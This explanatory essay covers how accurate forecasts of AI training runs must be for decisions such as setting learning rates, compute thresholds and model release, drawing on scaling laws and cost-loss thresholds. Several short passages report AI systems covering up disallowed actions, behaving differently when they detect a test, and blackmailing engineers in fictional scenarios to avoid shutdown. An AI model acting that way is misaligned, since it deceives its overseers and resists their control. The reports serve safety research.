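# How accurate predictions must be for different AI safety decisions

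## What can be predicted about a training run, and what is decided from it

A large language model is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on data. Training one of the largest models takes weeks or months, and the computation alone costs about $500 million (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Developers can seldom afford to train such a model twice, so they and the officials who regulate them must make many decisions based on predictions about what training will produce. Engineers choose settings before a run begins, and legislators write rules for models that do not exist yet. Some of these decisions can tolerate much larger prediction errors than others.

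### How developers train a model

A language model is a network of simple numerical units. The strengths of the connections between the units are the model's *parameters*, and large models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters in stages. In *pretraining*, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

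*Post-training* turns the base model into something people can use. In *fine-tuning*, the developer continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as well-written answers to questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, and an algorithm strengthens the tendencies that led to high-reward outputs. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check that a mathematical answer is right or that code works. Bengio and colleagues observe that gains in capability have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. However, the forecasting formulas with the best record describe pretraining.

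*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Pretraining takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Besides a compute budget, the developer has to choose the *hyperparameters*, which are settings that training does not change. An important one is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters.

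Engineers track pretraining by watching the *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token, or piece, of unseen text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. A loss of 2 (in natural logarithms) means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about one in seven, on geometric average. Developers run *evaluations* to find out what a model can do or tends to do. Many of these are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems. Others place the model in a staged situation and record what it does.

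### The scaling law for pretraining loss

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss or performance from its size, data or compute. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the size they care about. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the form in widest use, which they fitted to the losses of more than 400 models:

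loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated by the fit. E is the irreducible error, the loss that even an ideal predictor with unlimited data would have, because language is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for using a finite network, and it shrinks as the network grows. B/D^β is the corresponding penalty for training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. The exponents α and β determine how fast these penalties shrink. The returns diminish, so if α is 0.3, using ten times as many parameters only halves A/N^α.

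With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues minimised the formula under that constraint and concluded that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion. They reached the same conclusion by two other methods. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

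If a developer always splits the budget in the best way, loss depends on compute alone, and the formula reduces to L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute, c is the irreducible error and b is negative. OpenAI used this simpler form to predict GPT-4's loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the final loss on a body of its own code that was not in the training data. A graph in the report shows that the prediction was very close to the final loss, but OpenAI disclosed neither the size of the error nor the compute used, so outsiders had little means of checking the result.

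An open counterpart now exists. The model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (Marin Community, 2026) reports a forecast that the team registered in advance for a run of 10²³ FLOP, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

The formula does not guarantee such accuracy. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the predictions grew worse as the gap in compute widened. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Small-Scale Experiments*, that small models need thorough hyperparameter tuning before their results show any scaling law.

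### Loss, capability and behaviour

Loss is the easiest of the things people try to predict about a training run. It averages over an enormous number of tokens, so random variation largely cancels out, and researchers can place even a tiny model's loss on a curve.

*Downstream capability*, meaning what a model can do on tasks, is harder to predict. OpenAI also tried this for GPT-4, extrapolating the logarithm of its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, which limits the method to problems that smaller models can sometimes solve.

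The same difficulty affects hard benchmarks in general, because small models score near zero on them and leave no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard forecasts had a median error of 21 percentage points on three benchmarks, and that its new method cut this to 4.3. Scores on single tasks are also less regular than averages. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some improve steadily with scale while others plateau or get worse.

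Loss and capability are nevertheless connected. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they reach the same loss. But researchers often cannot tell in advance which capabilities a given loss will bring. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this mixture of "high-level predictability and low-level unpredictability" as a source of risk. Developers keep building bigger models because they can count on them being better overall, but they don't know which dangerous skills will come with the improvement.

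*Behaviour*, or disposition, is what a model tends to do rather than what it could do. One model may be able to break into a computer system yet refuse every request to do so, while another with equal skill does it unasked. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works at the AI company Anthropic, lists cyber exploits against real people and systems among the things that current AI systems have done, along with attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey also sees a need to anticipate how training will shape a model's *alignment*, which is roughly how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

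Forecasts of behaviour have a much weaker record than forecasts of loss, and the relevant experiments give mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to shape a model by training it, before post-training, on documents that portray misaligned AI. The model then scored worse on alignment in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods against ten well-defined failings, such as deception and flattery, and the strongest methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That increase is modest beside the factors of 300 and 10,000 in compute that loss forecasts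 have crossed, and a remedy that keeps working is weaker evidence of predictability than a number that someone predicted in advance.

Behaviour is also harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguishing tests from real use has become more common, so a good result may hold only in the test. Developers can also make a test less informative by training on scenarios like the ones it uses. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* (2026), a research digest, describes a case in which models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios suppressed the behaviour that the test measured, but separate audits found no less misalignment.

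### Regularities without a theory

All of these forecasts extend a measured pattern in how training behaves. Such a pattern is called a *regularity*, and people can use it for prediction even if no one can explain it. An explanatory theory would derive the pattern from how networks learn, so it would also give the conditions under which the pattern stops holding.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases. Astronomers could predict planetary positions from Kepler's ellipses for decades before Newton derived the ellipses from gravitation. The paper argues that a theory of deep learning is emerging, but grants that developers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error.

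Bengio and colleagues call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". The relationship has held across six orders of magnitude in model size, but it may break down at untested levels of compute or data. The standard formula does break down at the small end, because its data penalty grows without limit as the amount of data approaches zero. Yet a network that has learned nothing and spreads its guesses evenly over 128,256 possible tokens, the vocabulary of Marin's Delphi models, has a loss of just under 12. This failure is harmless because no one wants to train a model on so little data, but a good fit in the middle of the range does not reveal it.

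Performance can improve as scaling laws predict and still disappoint, because the laws cover technical metrics and a model's value to its users need not follow the same laws. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-4.5 improved in line with scaling laws, yet OpenAI discontinued it.

AI developers thus have *partial empirical understanding*, meaning that they know some regularities and roughly where these hold, but have no theory from which to derive them. People have built a lot with this kind of understanding before. Simon and colleagues give the example of steam engines, which came before thermodynamics.

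### What people decide from the predictions

The most routine decision is choosing a hyperparameter. An engineer tries several learning rates on small models and uses the results to predict which one will give the large model a low loss. Choosing a data mix is similar. The developer needs to know which of several mixes of web text, computer code and mathematics will produce the best model after pretraining. The developer may judge the model by its capabilities and behaviour as well as its loss.

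A legislature has a different problem if it requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to test it for dangerous capabilities. This threshold uses compute as a proxy for danger (a limit on loss could serve the same purpose), so it works only if the two correlate closely enough across many developers and over several years.

Once a run is under way, its developer has to decide whether to continue. If the loss matches the forecast at the halfway point, that is good evidence that the training is working properly. The loss curve is much less useful for predicting whether the finished model could help a novice make a biological weapon, which the developer may also want to know.

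The decision to release a model also depends on its behaviour. A company that offers a model to millions of people needs it to act acceptably in situations that no evaluation covered, including some that users will deliberately create.

Developers predict loss better than any other quantity. Loss bears directly on early decisions, such as the choice of learning rate, but less directly on later ones, such as whether to release the model, where a mistaken prediction can also do more harm. The question is which of these decisions today's known regularities can already support.

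## When a prediction is good enough for a decision

The *required reliability* of a prediction is the kind and degree of accuracy below which it would lead to a materially worse decision. An error of a fifth in an engineer's predicted learning rate probably does little harm, but a regulator who puts the chance of a catastrophe one percentage point too low may do a great deal. *Regret* measures how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best action available. The decision-maker has to decide how much regret is acceptable, and that determines what counts as materially worse.

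### Accuracy, calibration and confidence

A forecast's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy, which is how closely it matches what happens. *Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara, which can be accurate but worthless. A weather model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in slightly the wrong places will score badly, yet people in the region still benefit from the warning.

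Forecasters are *calibrated* if events they give a 10% probability happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) states that a predictor is calibrated if and only if no decision-maker could do better by systematically reading one forecast as another, for example by treating every "10%" as 30%. Users can therefore take calibrated forecasts at face value, but the forecasts may still not help them. If one in ten of a company's models has a dangerous flaw, a forecaster who gives every model a 10% chance of having one is perfectly calibrated, but the company still has no idea which models to withhold.

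The statistical confidence a decision needs depends on the consequences of being wrong. Researchers conventionally make a clinical trial large enough to show an effect at a fixed level of significance, often 5%. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* reanalysed a trial designed this way. With fewer participants, the trial became more likely to miss statistical significance, but the conclusion about whether to adopt the intervention hardly changed, because the intervention saved money and improved health. The convention was stricter than that decision required, but a 5% chance of wrongly approving a drug that might be lethal would be far too high.

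### The two-action rule

Suppose that a developer can either proceed, for instance by releasing a model, or hold back. Holding back costs C whatever happens, in lost revenue and in benefits that users go without. Proceeding costs nothing unless harm follows, in which case the loss is L, which is larger than C. Assume for now that holding back prevents the harm completely. If the probability of harm is p, proceeding has an expected cost of pL and holding back has a certain cost of C. The developer should hold back when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

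p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the *decision threshold*. If the harm would cost 20 times as much as holding back, the threshold is 5%.

The developer does not know p and has to use a forecast of it. An error in the forecast changes the choice only if the forecast and the true p lie on opposite sides of C/L. In that case the developer takes the action with the higher expected cost, and the regret is the difference between the two:

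regret = |pL − C| = L × |p − C/L|

If the forecast and the true p are on the same side of the threshold, the regret is zero, however large the forecast's error. The true p is the probability someone would assign after making the best use of all the available evidence. A developer who proceeds when the true p is 4% and the threshold is 5% has therefore chosen correctly, even if the harm then occurs.

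| Loss from harm (L) | Threshold (C/L) | Forecast | True p | Developer's choice | Better choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 C | 5% | 2% | 4% | proceed | proceed | 0 |
| 33.3 C | 3% | 2% | 4% | proceed | hold back | 0.33 C |
| 100 C | 1% | 2% | 4% | hold back | hold back | 0 |
| 100,000 C | 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.1% | proceed | hold back | 99 C |

The forecast is wrong by two percentage points in each of the top three rows, but this matters only when the threshold is 3%. Even then, the developer's regret is only a third of the loss from holding back, because the true probability is close to the threshold. In the bottom row, the error is about a twentieth as large in percentage points, but the regret is 300 times greater.

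When the forecast and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the true probability is no further from the threshold than from the forecast. An error of size e therefore causes regret of at most L × e, and keeping the error below C/L guarantees that regret stays below C. A developer with a threshold of 5% can tolerate an error of almost five percentage points. If L is 100,000 times C, the forecast must distinguish probabilities near 1 in 100,000.

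That last requirement mainly burdens people who want to proceed. If the true chance of such a large harm is 2%, even a very crude forecast will lead the developer to hold back, which is correct. The two kinds of mistake also have very different ceilings. Holding back without need never costs more than C, while proceeding wrongly can cost as much as L − C. (A stated probability of 1 in 100,000 is also only as good as the argument behind it, which may itself be wrong.)

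A forecasting method's output varies with the data it uses. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) cites a proof by the economist Charles Manski that regret across repeated samples equals the probability of a wrong choice times the resulting loss. If the threshold is 3%, the true p is 4% and the method gives a figure below 3% a quarter of the time, the regret is a quarter of the 0.33 C loss, or about 0.08 C. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021), Manski evaluates decision rules by their *maximum* regret and considers accuracy on test samples an unsatisfactory way to judge predictions. For a choice between two actions, a method can therefore be defined as reliable enough if its regret stays within the decision-maker's tolerance for every value of p they consider possible.

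If holding back would prevent only part of the harm, the threshold becomes the cost of the precaution divided by the part of the loss it would prevent, as Richardson shows in *Predictability and economic value*. For example, if a competitor is about to release a similar model, holding back may prevent only half of the harm, which raises a threshold of 5% to 10%. But someone who is risk-averse, and would pay extra to avoid a single very large loss, should hold back at a lower probability than C/L.

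### Rudner, Jeffrey and the seriousness of mistakes

Philosophers of science argued about a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. It argues that, since evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that the strength required depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the problem in that form. Philosophers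 now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the stakes matter but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the same probability might justify vaccinating the monkeys but not the children. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all therefore can't serve both the physician and the veterinarian. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the veterinarian. Jeffrey proposed that scientists report the probability and let each user combine it with their own judgment of how bad each possible error would be.

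Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and he conceded that the view depends on a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives hypotheses their probabilities.

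Jeffrey's advice suits AI evaluations well when evaluators can supply a meaningful probability. A team that reports "no dangerous capability found" has in effect chosen a threshold for all its readers. Those readers include a regulator who may set L much higher than the developer does, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Rudner's objection becomes more serious when the probabilities are tiny. To report 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, an evaluator has to decide which data to trust and how far to extrapolate, and nobody will see enough outcomes to check the estimate. Those choices are hard to separate from a view about which mistake would be worse.

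### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors often have to treat patients before they are certain of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the probability of disease at which treatment becomes the better choice. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula as

threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

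where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds 5%. This is the C/L rule in another notation. Treating a healthy patient corresponds to holding back without need, so H is C, while B is the loss avoided minus the cost of avoiding it, L − C. Substituting these gives C/L.

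Djulbegovic and colleagues observe that doctors have not widely used the model, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those at which they actually treat patients. They suggest that this is partly due to double counting. Some diseases are defined by the events that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, so an analyst can count the risk of the clot once in the probability of disease and again in the harm from disease.

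The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If p is the chance that a model *could* help someone make a biological weapon, L is the expected harm from a model with that ability, which already allows for the possibility that nobody misuses it. If p is instead the chance of an attack, L is the harm from the attack. An analyst who combines the second p with the first L will discount twice for the rarity of misuse and set the threshold too high.

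### Skill and value in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have used the cost-loss model since the early twentieth century, and they have the best data on how useful forecasts are for actual decisions. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a governor who can evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. If the evacuation costs a tenth of the loss it would avert, the governor should order it once the probability of a hurricane exceeds 10%.

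The value of a forecast depends heavily on who is using it. Richardson examined a single yes-or-no forecast, made five days ahead, of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a C/L of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast. Users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 did no better than if they had always or never taken precautions. When the forecasters ran many simulations and reported the share that predicted rain, every user did better than with the yes-or-no forecast, and a much wider range of users benefited. This supports Jeffrey's view that forecasters should report probabilities and leave the threshold to the user.

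Overall measures of skill can hide these differences. The European weather centre's forecasts of large pressure anomalies kept substantial skill for ten days by one common score, but had none after day eight by another, the Brier skill score. Richardson explains this by showing that the Brier skill score equals the average value to users whose C/L ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the first score is close to the value for the users whom the forecast suits best. Real users' ratios are not spread evenly, and the few published estimates are low: 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for authorities that grit winter roads.

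The more recent *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) found that even small changes in the task can reverse the ranking of two forecasting systems. It compared a machine-learning weather model with the European centre's conventional one. The two scored about the same on temperature 15 days ahead, but their value differed when simulated growers used them to decide whether to protect crops from frost. The machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, and up to 11% higher for crops that mild cold damages. The cost functions were invented, though plausible, but the explanation is general: a forecast has to be right in the region where the better action changes, and errors elsewhere do no harm. The two models differed much less in a wind-power task with 11 possible bids, where decisions depended on the whole range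 of outcomes.

AI developers should be wary of choosing a forecasting method by its average error across many benchmarks. If a decision depends on whether a model will exceed a particular level of hacking skill, the method has to be accurate around that level.

### Paying for a better prediction

Developers who are unsure can often run another test before they choose. The *value of information* is how much learning something first is expected to improve the decision, so it is the most a decision-maker should give up to learn it.

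*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI model decides whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure loses 150 and a cancellation earns nothing. The model may first inspect the safety evidence, which deducts 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. Compared with a success, a cancellation leaves the model 100 points worse off and a failure leaves it 250 points worse off, so C/L is 100/250, or 40%.

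Suppose that inspection always reveals whether the deployment would fail. If the probability of failure p is below 40%, the model would deploy without inspecting, so inspection saves it 150 points whenever the deployment would have failed and is worth 150p on average. Above 40%, the model would cancel without inspecting, so inspection gains it 100 points whenever the deployment would have succeeded and is worth 100(1 − p) on average. An inspection that deducts 10 points is worthwhile if p is between about 7% and 90%, and one that deducts 30 is worthwhile between 20% and 70%. An inspection that deducts 60 points can at best break even, which happens when p is exactly 40%.

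Pauker and Kassirer derived the same pattern for medicine. A doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing when it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test when it is in between. Even an accurate test isn't worth doing if no result would change the treatment. For example, suppose a heart test would put the probability of disease at 98% if abnormal and 76% if normal. A doctor who treats anyone above 50% has no use for the test, because they would treat the patient either way.

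In the general two-action case, where C is the cost of holding back and L is the loss if the developer goes ahead and the harm occurs, perfect information is worth at most C × (1 − C/L). This is always less than C, so a developer should never pay more for a prediction than holding back would cost. When delay is cheap, this is a strong argument against an elaborate forecasting effort. When delay would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a great deal of testing can be worth the money, provided some possible result would change the decision.

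### Five things a decision-maker may need

The C/L rule applies directly when someone has to compare a probability with a threshold. Many decisions about AI need a different, often less demanding, kind of accuracy.

An engineer who sets a learning rate needs only a value near the optimum. The loss is usually fairly flat there and rises roughly as the square of the error, so a small error raises it very little.

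A developer choosing between two data mixes needs only *a direction or ranking*. Suppose the forecast losses are 2.00 and 2.05, and both are too low by 0.10. The developer still picks the better mix, because the shared error cancels out. Errors that differ between the options can reverse the order, but they do so most easily when the options are nearly equal, and then the wrong choice makes little difference. Rankings are riskier when they come from small models and the order changes with scale.

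A legislature that regulates models above a certain amount of compute needs predictions that sort models into classes. The quality of the rule depends on how many dangerous models it lets through (false negatives) and how many harmless ones it catches (false positives). A 20% error in estimating compute makes no difference for a training run at ten times the legal limit, but it may misclassify a run just below the limit. The legislature should set the limit according to how bad each kind of error is. If missing a dangerous model is much worse than burdening a harmless one, it should accept many false positives, though not an unlimited number. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

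Sometimes the decision-maker needs *a bound with a margin*. A developer may want to continue a training run only if the model's score on a test of dangerous skills will stay below 60%. A forecast of 30% is good enough if the method never underestimates by more than 20 points, even though a 20-point error would be very large in loss prediction. Overestimates matter only if they cause the developer to stop unnecessarily. The required margin has to be calculated separately, from the record of past errors.

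The hardest thing to supply is *a limit on rare events*, such as assurance that fewer than one use in 100,000 will cause serious harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many tests this takes if none of them produces a harmful output. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be at an unacceptable level or at half that level. If the unacceptable level is 1 in 100, the regulator needs 915 independent tests. The number rises to 92,097 if the level is 1 in 10,000, and to 921,028 if it is 1 in 100,000. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 items.

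Tests that better distinguish unsafe models from safe ones can greatly reduce these numbers. Kaur imagines an expert attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. But someone has to establish both percentages first, and the one for safe models is particularly hard to estimate. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and passing more of them can't show that they do.

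### What raises or lowers the demand

Two decisions that need the same kind of prediction can tolerate different amounts of error. The size of the worst error usually matters more than the size of the typical one. For example, van Adrichem and colleagues report a median error for their benchmark forecasts, but readers can't tell from it how large the worst errors were. The worst error can also be of an unexpected kind. A poor choice of data mix normally does little harm, because it produces a slightly weaker model. But if one of the mixes contains text that teaches the model to deceive its users, the relevant L is the harm from a deceptive model, and a prediction of pretraining loss is no longer enough.

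*Reversibility* lowers the accuracy a prediction needs because it reduces L. When a developer can undo an action, the loss is limited to the harm done beforehand plus any loss from undoing it. If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 0.1%, but if prompt withdrawal would prevent nine tenths of the loss, the threshold rises to 1%. A developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded, so publishing needs a more accurate prediction than offering the same model through the company's own servers. Some harm is irreversible even when the model stays on those servers. The company can switch the model off within minutes, but a user who has already obtained working instructions for a weapon still has them.

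A developer can reverse a decision in time only if it notices the error, so *the speed of feedback* matters too. An engineer who sets the learning rate too high may see the loss rise sharply within hours and can restart from a saved copy. But if a training run is giving the model a tendency to sabotage code in rare circumstances, engineers could get new loss figures every few minutes and still not discover the problem. Fast feedback allows a prediction to be less accurate only if the feedback measures the predicted quantity and arrives before most of the harm is done.

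Repetition generally helps. A company that makes thousands of similar small decisions can compare its forecasts with the results, correct any bias and rely on good and bad luck to even out. None of this is possible for a one-off decision. Even with repetition, learning can be too slow to help when the stakes are very unequal. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) studies the worst loss that a user can suffer by trusting miscalibrated forecasts, with payoffs scaled so that the largest is 1. For the forecasts it considers, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of predictions. If L is 100,000 times C, holding back loses only 0.00001 on that scale. Ignoring constants, it would take about ten billion predictions to reduce the worst loss to that level. Repetition can also make matters worse when good outcomes can't offset a bad one.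 If each of 50 releases carries an independent 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

Finally, a decision-maker needs to know how large a forecast's error is likely to be. The developer in the earlier example will continue a run only if the model's score on dangerous skills stays below 60%. Across 100 comparable runs, a rough forecasting method has missed by at most 20 points. A newer method came within 3 points, but it has been tried on only two runs, both much smaller than the current one. Both methods now forecast a score of 30%. The newer method may well be more accurate, but the rough one gives the developer better grounds for continuing, because its record shows how wrong it tends to be. That record is useful only if the new run is comparable to the 100 old ones, which is difficult to judge. If the developer has since changed the reinforcement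 learning stage, the 20-point limit may no longer hold, and the developer may not find out until the run is over.

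## Choosing hyperparameters

Engineers use tests on small models to predict a good learning rate for a large one, since each test at full size would cost as much as the real training run. The predicted rate only has to be close to the best one, and a short calculation shows how close.

### Why small errors cost little

Learning rates range over several orders of magnitude, so engineers compare them by ratio. Let ν be the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, so that adding 1 to ν doubles the rate, and let ν* be the value that gives the lowest final loss, L*. Near ν*, the loss is approximately

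L(ν) = L* + S(ν − ν*) + ½H(ν − ν*)²

where S is the slope of the loss curve at ν* and H is its curvature. A smooth curve is level at its lowest point, so S is zero and the formula becomes

L(ν) = L* + ½H(ν − ν*)²

The penalty for an error therefore grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the penalty to a quarter. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) bases its analysis of learning rates on this formula.

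Suppose that H is 0.02. A learning rate that is too high or too low by a factor of 1.5 then raises the loss by about 0.003 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). A factor of 2 raises it by 0.01 nats, and a factor of 4 raises it by 0.04. The formula also gives the largest acceptable error in ν, which is √(2ε/H) if the engineer will accept a loss that is higher by ε. For an increase of 0.01 nats, any learning rate between half and twice the best one is acceptable.

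The value 0.02 roughly matches the results for a 707-million-parameter model in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), if the paper's logarithms are base 2 like its grid of learning rates. Loss is more sensitive to the learning rate in other setups. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) studied a training method that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. In one of its tests, halving or doubling the best rate of a 3.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.07 nats, which implies an H of about 0.13. For a 208-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data, halving the best rate raised the loss by only 0.03 nats.

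Loss falls so slowly with compute that even these small differences can take a lot of compute to make up. Yang and colleagues calculated that training long enough to make up a gap of 0.0066 nats, caused by a badly chosen rate, would take 17% more compute. If the same percentage applied to a run with $500 million of compute, the mistake would cost $85 million. For the developer, the only harm is a slightly weaker model or a larger bill.

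The parabola also holds some distance from the optimum. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 models in each of three settings, including a small language model, and varied several hyperparameters at once. A quadratic surface plus random noise fitted the results over a third to a half of the range they searched. The approximation fails further out, and Kalra and Barkeshli warn that training becomes unstable when the learning rate is much too high. But in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the loss rose faster below the optimum than above it, so erring on the low side is not necessarily safer.

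Finding the bottom of the parabola doesn't take many trials. The hypersphere study trained its 208-million-parameter model at eight learning rates for each of five amounts of data, fitted a parabola, and then refitted it with every subset of the eight. With five rates, the average error was at most 4.1% in the estimated best rate and at most 0.04%, or about 0.001 nats, in the estimated lowest loss. Training at a rate 4% off would add less than that to the loss, about 0.0002 nats even with an H of 0.13.

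### Keeping the best rate fixed as models grow

The engineer still has to use the small model's result to choose the learning rate for the large one. One approach is to set up the models so that the best rate stays the same at every size. The best-known method is *maximal update parametrization*, or μP, which deals with changes in a network's width, the number of units in each layer.

Each unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all n units in the layer before it. If training nudges all n weights in a coordinated direction, the sum changes by n times as much as any single term. The same learning rate therefore has twice the effect in a network twice as wide. μP cancels this by dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by n. It leaves the embedding layer's rate unchanged, because that layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't add anything up across the width. The engineer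 tunes one base rate on a small model, then uses these rules to set the rate for every layer of the large one. *σTransfer* (2026) recounts the original demonstration, in which researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings for one with 6.7 billion. The search used about 7% as much compute as a single pretraining run of the large model.

The theory behind μP only partly explains why it works. Its derivation assumes, among other things, that the number of training steps and the amount of data stay fixed as the network widens, but developers increase both. Kalra and Barkeshli identified four differences between μP and the standard setup and trained models with all 16 combinations of them. Nearly all of the benefit came from μP's faster learning rate in the embedding layer. With that change alone, the standard setup transferred learning rates about as well as μP did.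 Engineers had been relying on a pattern that held in practice, even though most of the changes the theory prescribed contributed little.

Kalra and Barkeshli also proposed three measures of how well a setup transfers. The first is *predictability*: how closely a single formula fits the losses at all widths and learning rates. μP's error on this measure was about a third of the standard setup's. Another is the loss penalty, since a setup might transfer beautifully and still produce worse models. The remaining measure, *robustness*, concerns whether mistakes matter more or less as models grow. Suppose that, as the width n increases,

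- the improvement still available from more width shrinks as n^−α
- the gap between the current best rate and its final value shrinks as n^−β
- the curvature H changes as n^γ.

The penalty for a transferred rate is proportional to the curvature times the square of the gap, so it scales as n^(γ − 2β). Dividing this by the remaining improvement gives n^κ, where κ = α − 2β + γ. If κ is negative, the penalty becomes negligible compared with the gain from a larger model. In tests with a fixed number of training steps, κ for μP was −2.6. However, when Kalra and Barkeshli increased the data along with the model, κ rose towards zero as they strengthened *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Developers normally use weight decay and train larger models on more data, so this less favourable result is closer to practice. The largest models had about a billion parameters, and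 each configuration had only one run.

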